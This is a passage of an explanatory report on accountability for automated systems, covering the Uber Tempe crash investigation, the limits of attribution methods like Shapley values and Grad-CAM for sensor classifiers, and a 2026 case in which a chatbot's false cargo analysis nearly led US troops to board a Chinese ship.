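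A streaming service's records show that the backup driver's account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The camera footage does not show what she was looking at, because the bottom of the console was out of view. The NTSB concluded that it was her personal phone, since the camera had recorded her putting a phone there before the drive. She had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradict this. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports her lawyers' claim that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded guilty, these accounts were never tested at trial.

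The video from the front of the car was misleading too. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that even an attentive driver would have had little chance of avoiding her. But investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video implied. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew where to look, so an ordinary driver would have had to be closer to see her. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

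### Who answered for the death

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Smart Cities Dive reports that she doubted the accuracy of the collision video and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

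The case then went back to Maricopa County. Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez's one job was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that a collision was "not a question of if but when" because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, NHPR reports.

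The NTSB published its findings on Uber eight months after Polk had cleared the company. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule that way in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

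The agency nevertheless named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. The recordings show when Vasquez looked down, but they cannot settle whether her conduct should rank above Uber's. The argument for ranking it higher is that Uber prohibited phone use and she had time to prevent the collision. Much of the argument against doing so comes from the NTSB itself, which says that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times. Uber, like the US Army with its Patriot crews, relied on people to catch the machine's errors and did little to make sure they could.

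The NTSB's finding of "probable cause" is not a legal verdict. The agency does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### What cars must record

Investigators depended on Uber alone for the most important evidence, its software's object categories and predicted paths. The Volvo's own recorders kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. That data confirmed the speeds in Uber's records.

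Ordinary cars have event data recorders, which store measurements such as speed and braking from the last seconds before a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, issued a rule, *Event Data Recorders* (2024), that extends the recording from 5 seconds at two readings per second to 20 seconds at ten per second. This raises the number of readings of each measurement from about 10 to about 200. At Tempe, a 5-second recording would have started after the first radar detection. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) delayed the change, and manufacturers now have to phase it in over four years from September 2028.

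A separate order for automated driving, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, requires the companies it names to report certain crashes. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that the system must have been engaged within 30 seconds before the crash, and that a death or a trip to hospital is enough to require a report. The current version, in force since June 2025, is looser for cars that only assist a driver. Consumer Reports objected that the makers of these cars no longer have to report a crash just because the car had to be towed away. In 2026 the agency moved to extend the reporting requirement.

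Uber would have to report the Tempe collision under this order. But neither the order nor the recorder rule requires a company to keep a second-by-second list of the categories its software assigned. Investigators used such a list to discover that the car had kept losing track of Herzberg's movement.

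## Whether explanation methods show what a sensor classifier relied on

The records from the Tempe collision could not show why the software assigned Elaine Herzberg the categories it did. Attribution methods are meant to answer that kind of question by scoring each part of the input. People usually view the scores as a heat map over the recording, and the map can look convincing even if it doesn't show what the classifier relied on.

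### Dividing a score between two sensors

Suppose a fence detector combines a vibration sensor with a radar. Its alarm score is 0 with neither signal, 0.2 with vibration alone, 0.1 with radar alone and 0.9 with both. An alarm sounds at 0.9, and someone asks how much each sensor contributed.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, add the signals one at a time in every possible order and average what each one adds. If vibration comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 0.2. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9. The averages are

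vibration = ½ × (0.2 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5

radar = ½ × (0.1 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.4

With n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The values always add up to the difference between the full score and the empty one, here 0.9.

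Neither sensor can produce a fairly high score by itself, although the Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.4 make it look as if either could. A different detector that added 0.5 for vibration and 0.4 for radar would have the same Shapley values. With an alarm threshold of 0.4, that detector would sound for either signal alone, while the original sounds only when both occur together. Someone who had only the Shapley values could not tell which detector was installed on the fence.

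An interaction index measures how the combined effect of two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. It is the score with both inputs, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither, which here gives 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. A positive index means that the signals do more together than separately, and a negative one means that they partly duplicate each other. The index is zero for the detector that only adds.

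The number of combinations doubles with every extra input. Two inputs have four combinations, but 30 inputs have more than a billion, and a seismic recording has thousands of samples. Programs therefore test only some of the combinations or group the samples into a few large pieces.

### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoid the combinations by using the network's gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient at the recording itself can mislead, because a score that has already reached its maximum barely responds even to a decisive input. The method therefore starts from a baseline, such as silence, and averages the gradient along a straight path to the real recording:

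IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the recording, x′ is the baseline, F is the score, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the recording. These attributions also add up to the difference between the recording's score and the baseline's score.

The formula F = 0.2v + 0.1r + 0.6vr reproduces the fence detector's four scores, with v for vibration and r for radar. The gradient for vibration is 0.2 + 0.6r, which rises from 0.2 to 0.8 along the path and averages 0.5. The gradient for radar averages 0.4. Integrated gradients therefore match the Shapley values here, and they also don't show that the score depends on vibration and radar occurring together.

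The first factor in the formula, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero whenever an input equals its baseline value. Suppose a program like those on a warship represents a missing IFF reply as 0, and the baseline is also 0. The missing reply then gets an attribution of zero, even if it was the main reason for the label "missile". It can get a nonzero attribution only if someone chooses a baseline in which the aircraft answered.

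Grad-CAM looks at a later stage of the calculation. Many networks slide small filters along a recording, and each filter in the last such layer produces a map of where it responded. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate how the category's score changes with each value in each map.
2. Average these gradients over each map to get one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
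4. Set negative values to zero and stretch the result to the length of the recording.

In symbols, the heat at position t is max(0, Σ wₖAₖ(t)), where Aₖ is the k-th map and wₖ its weight. The last layer is usually much coarser than the recording, so the heat is blurred. The fourth step also discards evidence against the category.

### What the maps show for earthquakes and explosions

Kharita and colleagues applied integrated gradients to QuakeXNet, using representative recordings from each category. For earthquakes, the high attributions were between 5 and 15 hertz, mainly where the S waves arrived. For explosions, they were between 1 and 5 hertz, at the arrival of the P waves and in the long trail of vibration afterward. For surface events, they were mostly below 5 hertz, and for noise, they were spread widely.

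This agrees with what seismologists know about the two sources, which is encouraging. But the recordings also have much of their energy in those bands, with explosions in the dataset strongest at 1 to 3 hertz and earthquakes above 5. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so with a silent baseline the loud parts of a recording tend to get high attributions anyway. The maps also can't be used to tell whether the network recognizes blasts or particular quarries, because P waves from a familiar quarry would appear in the same place.

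Abdullin, Anikiev and Bin Waheed (2025), in *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection*, used both of the other methods on PhaseNet, a network that detects P and S waves. They used recordings of tiny earthquakes caused by hydraulic fracturing in Canada. Grad-CAM put most of the heat around the P wave and some around the S wave. In noisier recordings the heat spread out, and in pure noise it had no clear focus. The researchers judged this by eye and did not measure how well the heat matched the arrival times.

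To calculate Shapley values, they treated the sensor's three channels (east, north and vertical) as the inputs and replaced missing channels with zeros. Three channels have only eight combinations, so they could calculate the values exactly. They concluded that vertical motion drives the detection of P waves, as physics would suggest.

The paper's own figures are less clear. The average contribution to the P-wave score was 0.30 for the vertical channel, 0.31 for east and 0.33 for north. The vertical channel contributed most in half of the windows with an event, but also in half of the windows with only noise. Blanking out the vertical channel slightly raised the network's F1 score for detecting events, from 0.964 to 0.972, perhaps because S waves show up well on the other two channels.

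The interaction index was more informative. East and north duplicated each other in more than 80% of windows, which suggested that the network needed only one of the two. Removing either changed the F1 score by less than 0.01.

Abdullin and colleagues then used the explanations to screen detections. PhaseNet normally reports an event when the higher of its P and S scores passes a threshold. They instead calculated six Shapley values, one for each channel and wave type, and reported an event when the average size of these values reached 0.18. In a test on 4,500 events and 4,500 windows of noise, misses fell from 186 to 140 and false alarms rose from 45 to 50. Over 50 repetitions with different random samples, the new rule had the better F1 score 86% of the time. Its advantage was larger in heavy noise.

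The improvement may not come from the explanations. The three Shapley values for each wave type add up to its score minus the score the network gives a blank recording. If all six values are positive, their average is therefore about one-sixth of the sum of the P and S scores, and the new rule in effect requires that sum to be at least about 1.08. Adding the two scores might have worked as well, but Abdullin and colleagues compare their rule only with one that uses the higher score.

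The five extra false alarms would also matter more in continuous use. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, nearly all of them noise, so false alarms would rise from about 29 to 32 a day.

### Explanations based on impossible radar readings

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many small random changes to an input and records how the model responds. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the responses, by choosing the weights that minimize

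Σ closeness × (model's output − weighted sum)² + a penalty for large weights

where "closeness" gives more influence to altered inputs that resemble the original. The weights are the explanation.

Ordinary LIME changes each feature independently, but sensor features often depend on one another. Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management*, examined a simulated radar whose program divides each 2.5-second cycle between tracking up to five targets and searching for new ones. The program's inputs include each target's position and the uncertainty of that position, which grows with distance. LIME varies the two separately, so it can test the program on a distant target whose position is known almost perfectly, a combination the radar would rarely if ever produce.

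Lu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the uncertainty from the other inputs, and let LIME vary only those inputs. The average difference between the time the explanation predicted for a target and the time the program allotted fell from 2.27 to 1.95. If these figures are in seconds, as the formula implies, the improved explanations were still off by most of a cycle on average.

The study also tested the explanations by using them to control the radar. On its measure of performance, ordinary LIME scored 40,100, the corrected version 44,900 and the program 43,900. A faithful copy would have matched the program's score rather than exceeded it, although the study counts the result as a success for the corrected version. The correction also increased the time needed to explain a decision from 0.42 to 1.7 seconds.

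### Recognizing vehicles by the ground around them

Attribution has been more useful in showing flaws in radar image classifiers. Synthetic aperture radar images the ground day or night, in any weather. The usual test for recognizing vehicles in these images is MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Networks now reach about 99% accuracy on it.

Each image also contains the ground around the vehicle, which radar engineers call clutter. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), Schumacher and colleagues discovered in 2004 and 2005 that several classifiers exploited clutter shared by the training and test images. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps, to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. Researchers had already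 found the fault through ordinary experiments, and the heat maps showed which vehicles it affected.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values to measure how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background clutter each contributed to a network's classification. When they left a region out of the calculation, they replaced it with random values. Clutter received between 27% and 50% of the attribution in eight networks. The network with the highest clutter share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so test accuracy did not reveal the reliance on clutter.

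Part of the cause was that the brightness contrast between vehicle and ground varied by vehicle type, in much the same way in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues randomized the contrast, clutter's share fell, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

Shaya tested the same thing by hiding parts of the images. He trained separate networks on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and on the square alone. He also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of surroundings.

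| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The second row shows that the ground alone contains enough information to identify most vehicles in familiar scenes. Shaya trained a new network for each row, so this does not show that a network trained on whole images uses that information. The last column is better evidence that it does. In new scenes, the networks that saw whole images did worse than those that saw only the square, so the extra ground had misled them. But hiding the ground outside the square raised accuracy by only eight points, so most of the drop in new scenes must have other causes, though the square itself still contained some ground.

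Training on more radar data did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, was about as accurate as Shaya's main network on whole images of familiar scenes. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X was four to six points more accurate, so it had learned even more from the ground.

Another of Shaya's experiments produced an error that a heat map would probably miss. He trained networks on 30 types of vehicle seen from two heights and ten other types seen from only the first. He then tested all 40 from the second height. When the two viewing angles differed by 45 degrees, the networks recognized the ten types only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had training images from the second height. They labelled nearly 90% of the images of those ten types as one of the other 30. Shaya thinks the networks had learned that anything seen from the second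 height must be one of the 30. A heat map could be centred on the vehicle and still not reveal this, because it shows where the evidence was but not how the network used it.

Sound classifiers take similar shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes networks trained on recordings in which a second sound had been deliberately added to the target sound, such as wind to birdsong. For four of the five target sounds, the networks did better when the added sound was present and worse than normally trained networks when it was absent. A classifier used with a forest microphone could learn to recognize elephants partly by other sounds in the elephant recordings.

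### Testing whether a map depends on the network

A program that marked the strongest parts of a seismogram would highlight the P and S waves without using a classifier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks for whether a heat map depends on what the classifier learned. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. In both cases the heat map should change. Two methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still give people no useful information.

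Newer methods can fail too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomizing the last three layers of an image network left the maps from a method called SplitLRP almost unchanged, with similarities to the originals of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures.

The result of the randomization check also depends on how researchers compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a network for medical images with a built-in explanation, which seemed to fail the check by one measure and passed by another. After randomization, the built-in map had a similarity of 0.96 to the original, where 1 means identical. But the tenth of the image that it ranked highest overlapped with the original top tenth by only 11%, about what chance would produce. Integrated gradients changed the most, with a similarity of 0.63. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a newer form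 of the check that averages over slightly altered copies of the input to make the results more stable.

Kharita and colleagues compared their maps with known physics but did not test them by randomizing QuakeXNet's weights, which would take little extra work. If maps from the randomized network still highlighted 1 to 5 hertz for explosions, that pattern would come from the recordings and not from anything the network had learned.

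### Why methods disagree

Different explanation methods often produce different heatmaps for the same decision, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In one example from *qZACH-ViT*, some methods marked a narrow strip low in the image, while others spread the heat widely.

This does not always mean that one of them is wrong. The fence detector has at least three correct answers:

| Question | Vibration | Radar |
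|---|---|---|
| How much does the signal add when the other is absent? | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| How much would the score fall if the signal disappeared? | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| How much does the signal add on average over both orders? | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An investigator who wants to know whether the alarm would have sounded without the radar needs the second row, because the third row, the Shapley result, does not show this. A heat map is therefore hard to use as evidence without a statement of what it measures, and someone with several maps could pick the most convenient one.

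### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers have mostly tested attribution methods on time-series data, such as vibration readings, by blanking out the moments a method ranks highest and checking whether the classifier's confidence falls. The result depends on what replaces the deleted part, because a stretch of zeros can itself be an unusual input for the network. *GRAIL* (2026), whose data include industrial sensor recordings, therefore scores each method with two kinds of replacement.

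In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked the deletion test itself. They hid simple patterns, such as a pulse or a wave, in random noise and trained networks to tell strong patterns from weak ones or long patterns from short ones. Because they knew where each pattern was, they could also check directly whether a map had highlighted it.

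The two tests barely agreed, with correlations ranging from −0.18 to 0.29, where 1 would mean they ranked the maps identically. Maps located the stronger or longer pattern better in seven of eight datasets, but deletion test scores were better for the weaker or shorter one in six. Baer and colleagues caution that a network may use only part of a pattern, such as the point where a level changes. A map that correctly marked only that point would score badly for missing the rest.

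The results for a single method also varied between networks. For long pulses, integrated gradients scored 0.71 on one network and 0.31 on another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both networks were more than 90% accurate.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoided the problem of unused patterns by measuring what the classifier used. They turned the outline of each cartoon bird into a series of distances from the bird's centre. To measure how much the classifier relied on a wing, they removed the wing from the drawing, recalculated the series and noted the change in the output. They then compared the explanations with these measured effects.

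| Method | Overlap with the measured effects (1 is perfect) | Ranking of important moments above others (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, which hides random stretches of the series | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| T-SHAP, Shapley values for windows of time | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| T-SHAP, version with selected regions | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| KernelSHAP, estimated Shapley values for single moments | 0.01 | 0.50 |

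No method came close to the measured effects, and KernelSHAP did no better than chance. It treated up to 1,251 moments as separate inputs, although neighbouring moments in a series are closely related. The classifier was weak, with an F1 score of 0.63, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this does not matter because an explanation should describe even a bad classifier correctly. Bird outlines differ greatly from footsteps or radar echoes, so the methods may rank differently on data from real sensors.

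In the study's test on simple tables of numbers, the scores depended heavily on how the study defined the right answer. Plain gradients scored 0.98 and integrated gradients 0.64. The study defined an input's true importance as the change in output when that input falls by one small step, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients measure something different, because they compare the input with a distant baseline.

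### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who has to act on an alarm. Suppose guards accept 80% of correct alarms and 60% of false ones, and these figures rise to 95% and 75% after they start seeing heat maps. The guards trust the system more but are no better at telling correct alarms from false ones.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. It also cites evidence that explanations can help when they show where the model's reasoning differs from the person's own.

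The form of the explanation also matters. According to research summarized in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), explanations of causes helped people notice when an AI was wrong. Misleading pictures were often more persuasive than misleading text, and the two together misled people most. When picture and text contradicted each other, people were more likely to question the answer. Heat maps therefore call for caution. If a network mistakes a small earthquake for a blast, a map centred on the P wave could make the mistake more convincing.

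*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a kind of help called "Top-2", which let people see answers from the AI, on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. It raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions that the AI had got right, and by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, on the 76 that it had got wrong. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, but that is open to doubt because correct advice should help more than wrong advice, and people did not do measurably worse when the AI was wrong.

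The other kind of help split the question into smaller tasks and did not show the AI's answers. People's scores no longer differed between questions the AI had got right and those it had got wrong, but the help no longer benefited them. On the questions the AI had got right, they scored 25 points lower than with Top-2. Operators who never see the machine's label avoid being misled by it but also lose the chance to learn from it.

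*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that explain the system and those that make people consider the evidence themselves. An alarm panel using the second approach might show the guard the camera picture and ask for a judgment before revealing the classifier's label.

None of these experiments involved people watching fences or radar screens with minutes to decide, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen in those settings. User studies also differ in what they measure, from satisfaction and trust to task performance. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 of them because the field had no common way to organize these measures. A finding of higher trust alone does not establish whether people caught more errors.

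### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*).

Her main argument is that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. If it reproduced everything the model did, nobody would need the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. She also argues that a heat map shows which parts of the input a network used but not how it used them, as in Shaya's experiment with viewing angles. She disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features.

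The Pacific Northwest study partly supports her. Its random forest used features that seismologists understand, and it came within three to five points of the best networks on the balanced test. It did about as well with the 20 most important features as with all 62. Several of the top features measured kurtosis, which is high when a signal has a few sharp peaks. Kurtosis ranged from about 0 to 1 for noise, 2 to 25 for explosions and 6 to 60 for earthquakes.

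The values for explosions and earthquakes overlap between 6 and 25, so no single cut-off separates them, and one feature alone gave an F1 score of only 60%. The forest has too many trees for a person to follow by eye, even if every feature has a clear meaning. It also did worse on recordings from routine monitoring, where it recognized 77% of surface events, compared with 97% for the best network. Much of the argument for opaque models is based on raw signals like these, in which the useful features are hard to name in advance.

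Another reply is that people can read a rule and still not notice that it is wrong, as with the Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile. In experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

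An attribution can be useful even if it is imperfect. Grad-CAM and Shapley values gave researchers good reason to suspect that radar classifiers depended on clutter, and the researchers could confirm this by hiding the vehicle. Explaining a single alarm to an operator or a court is more demanding, because there may be no time or data to check the attribution map.

Some researchers now build networks in which the evidence given as an explanation is part of the calculation. *TimeSliver* (2026) and *AnchorMoE* (2026) do this for readings over time, and both test the explanations on artificial data with known answers. Such designs still need testing, and these tests have the same weakness as earlier ones. One of *AnchorMoE*'s datasets contains a faint background shift that also differs between categories, but the answer key marks only the main pattern. If the network used the shift, an accurate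 explanation would include it and lose marks.

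## A false intelligence report written with a chatbot

A chatbot gives its answer and its reasons in ordinary sentences, which take less skill to interpret than a heat map. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an American military analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship. CNN reported that the answer was wrong and nearly led armed troops to board the ship.

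### From a cargo list to an armed boarding

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

According to Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, the report began with information about the ship's manifest, its list of cargo, from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot, which combined open sources with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) from classified databases. The chatbot's answer wrongly linked the cargo to nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

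Officials did not examine the report closely until shortly before the planned operation, when they discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake. The Argentine outlet Perfil reports in *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* that the officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies.

All of this comes from people CNN did not name. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) and Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* give the number of sources for each claim. Slashdot quotes the CNN story at length.

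| Claim | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | One |

Four sources are better than one, but they may all have relied on the same internal account. The claim about a war is one person's opinion, and Perfil points out that the public evidence is too thin to tell whether a boarding would have led to a fight with China.

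CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The ship's name and the date are not public either. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented a connection or misread an ambiguous entry. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, lists certain vacuum pumps and carbon fibres as goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. A cargo entry for such goods would fit a weapons program and a factory equally well, just as the same vibration could come from an elephant or a cow.

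### What officials have said

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately answer either, according to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*. A Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on "specific intelligence reports" or "alleged operational planning" and is committed to rigorous verification of intelligence.

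Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate, as IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported on 22 September. Their letter, which Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes at length, also cites reports that an AI targeting system used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, Iran. The senators asked whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed.

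The letter relies on public reports and refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning false but plausible output, so it is not independent confirmation. It also differs slightly from the press accounts in saying that Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the false intelligence. Israel National News says only that the underlying information came from that command.

### How the doubt disappeared

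The elephant detector at Melagiri sorts vibrations into two categories separated by a threshold, so anyone can see that a score of 601 barely counts as "elephant". The chatbot had no fixed list of cargo types and could produce any description, including one that combined what the goods were with what somebody intended to do with them. "Components of a nuclear weapons program" describes both the goods and their intended use, but a manifest is poor evidence of intended use.

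At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the program picks one. Chatbots seldom display these probabilities, which measure how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. For example, if a model gives two phrases for the same pump a probability of 40% each, it gives that meaning a probability of 80%, but neither figure shows this.

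Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, developed a way to recover some of this information. They put the same question to a model several times, group the answers by meaning, and calculate

H = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. If ten answers about a cargo all mean "centrifuge parts", H is 0. If four mean "centrifuge parts", three "dental equipment" and three "food machinery", H is about 1.09, a warning that the model may be making things up. The method misses errors that a model makes consistently. For example, a misleading intercept in the database could produce the same wrong answer ten times.

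Rewriting an answer can remove the doubt it expressed. Suppose a chatbot writes that a cargo entry "could refer to pumps suitable for uranium enrichment", and a second request turns this into a report headed "Vessel carrying nuclear weapons components". If there is a 50% chance that the entry means such pumps, and 2% of such pumps go to weapons programs, the heading has a 1% chance of being true. Nobody has published the real chatbot's first answer, so it is impossible to say whether it expressed doubt that the analyst's second use of AI then removed.

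Official formats are supposed to preserve uncertainty. In Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, the US Director of National Intelligence asked analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and gave fixed meanings to words of probability. "Likely", for instance, means 55% to 80%. But a language model can write "likely" because intelligence reports often contain the word, and a reader who knows the directive would then mistake it for an analyst's estimate.

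*Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (Chip.pl, 2026), an article on a Polish technology site, calls this a kind of "authority laundering". A person who reads an answer in a chatbot window knows to be careful, but the next person sees a normal report from an analyst. Automation bias therefore describes the analyst's mistake better than that of the later readers, who apparently did not know that a machine had identified the cargo.

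Formatting is an ordinary use of these tools. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, the Pentagon promoted its own platform, GenAI.mil, partly for formatting documents. It is unclear whether the analyst used it. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different tools and share no single set of rules for verifying AI output before acting on it.

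As Chip.pl notes, people were involved at every step, and a person stopped the operation. The check worked, but it came late. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers only 360 nautical miles in a day, so officials probably had far longer to recheck the intelligence than Captain Rogers had on the Vincennes. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, the Fudan University researcher Shen Yi warns of the risks of putting speed before verification. That warning applies well here, because the ship was moving slowly and the military had little reason to skip the check.

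### Language models and sensor readings

The analyst's question was mostly about text. Researchers have also given language models readings from physical sensors, either as long lists of numbers or as short summaries that another program prepared.

Results with raw numbers have been mixed. In *HARGPT* (2024), Ji, Zheng and Wu gave GPT-4 raw readings from motion sensors worn by people and asked it to work out the activity step by step, and it did better than the conventional classifiers they compared it with. In *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (2024), Merrill and colleagues asked models to choose which of several scenarios had produced a series of numbers, a task closer to what a guard has to do with an alarm. The models did only slightly better than chance, and up to 30 percentage points worse than people. The tasks probably explain much of the difference,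 because walking has a regular rhythm that textbooks describe, while an arbitrary series may have no familiar feature.

Later studies have mostly processed the signal before giving it to a language model. In *Using LLMs for Late Multimodal Sensor Fusion for Activity Recognition* (2025), Demirel and colleagues at Apple used smaller models to turn sound and motion recordings into short text descriptions and predictions. A language model then combined these to identify what the person was doing. With 12 activities to choose from, it did much better than chance without any training for the task. But the language model never receives the recordings, so it can detect a wrong description of a sound only if the motion data contradict it.

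In *LLM-based Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Tao and colleagues (2025) calculated standard features from vibration recordings of machine bearings, wrote them out as text, and trained a language model on that text. Adding training data from other machines improved accuracy by about 10%. The method is close to an ordinary classifier because engineers still choose the features and the fault categories.

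*Can Large Language Models Identify Materials from Radar Signals?* (Zhu, Deng and Chen, 2025) describes software that does not limit answers to a fixed list. It reduces a radar echo to a few physical quantities and gives the language model reference material about them. In preliminary tests, the model could distinguish several common materials. Allowing other answers avoids the Melagiri problem, in which a wild ox can only be labelled an elephant or a cheetah. It also makes errors harder to count, since someone has to decide whether "coated wood" is a correct answer for "plywood".

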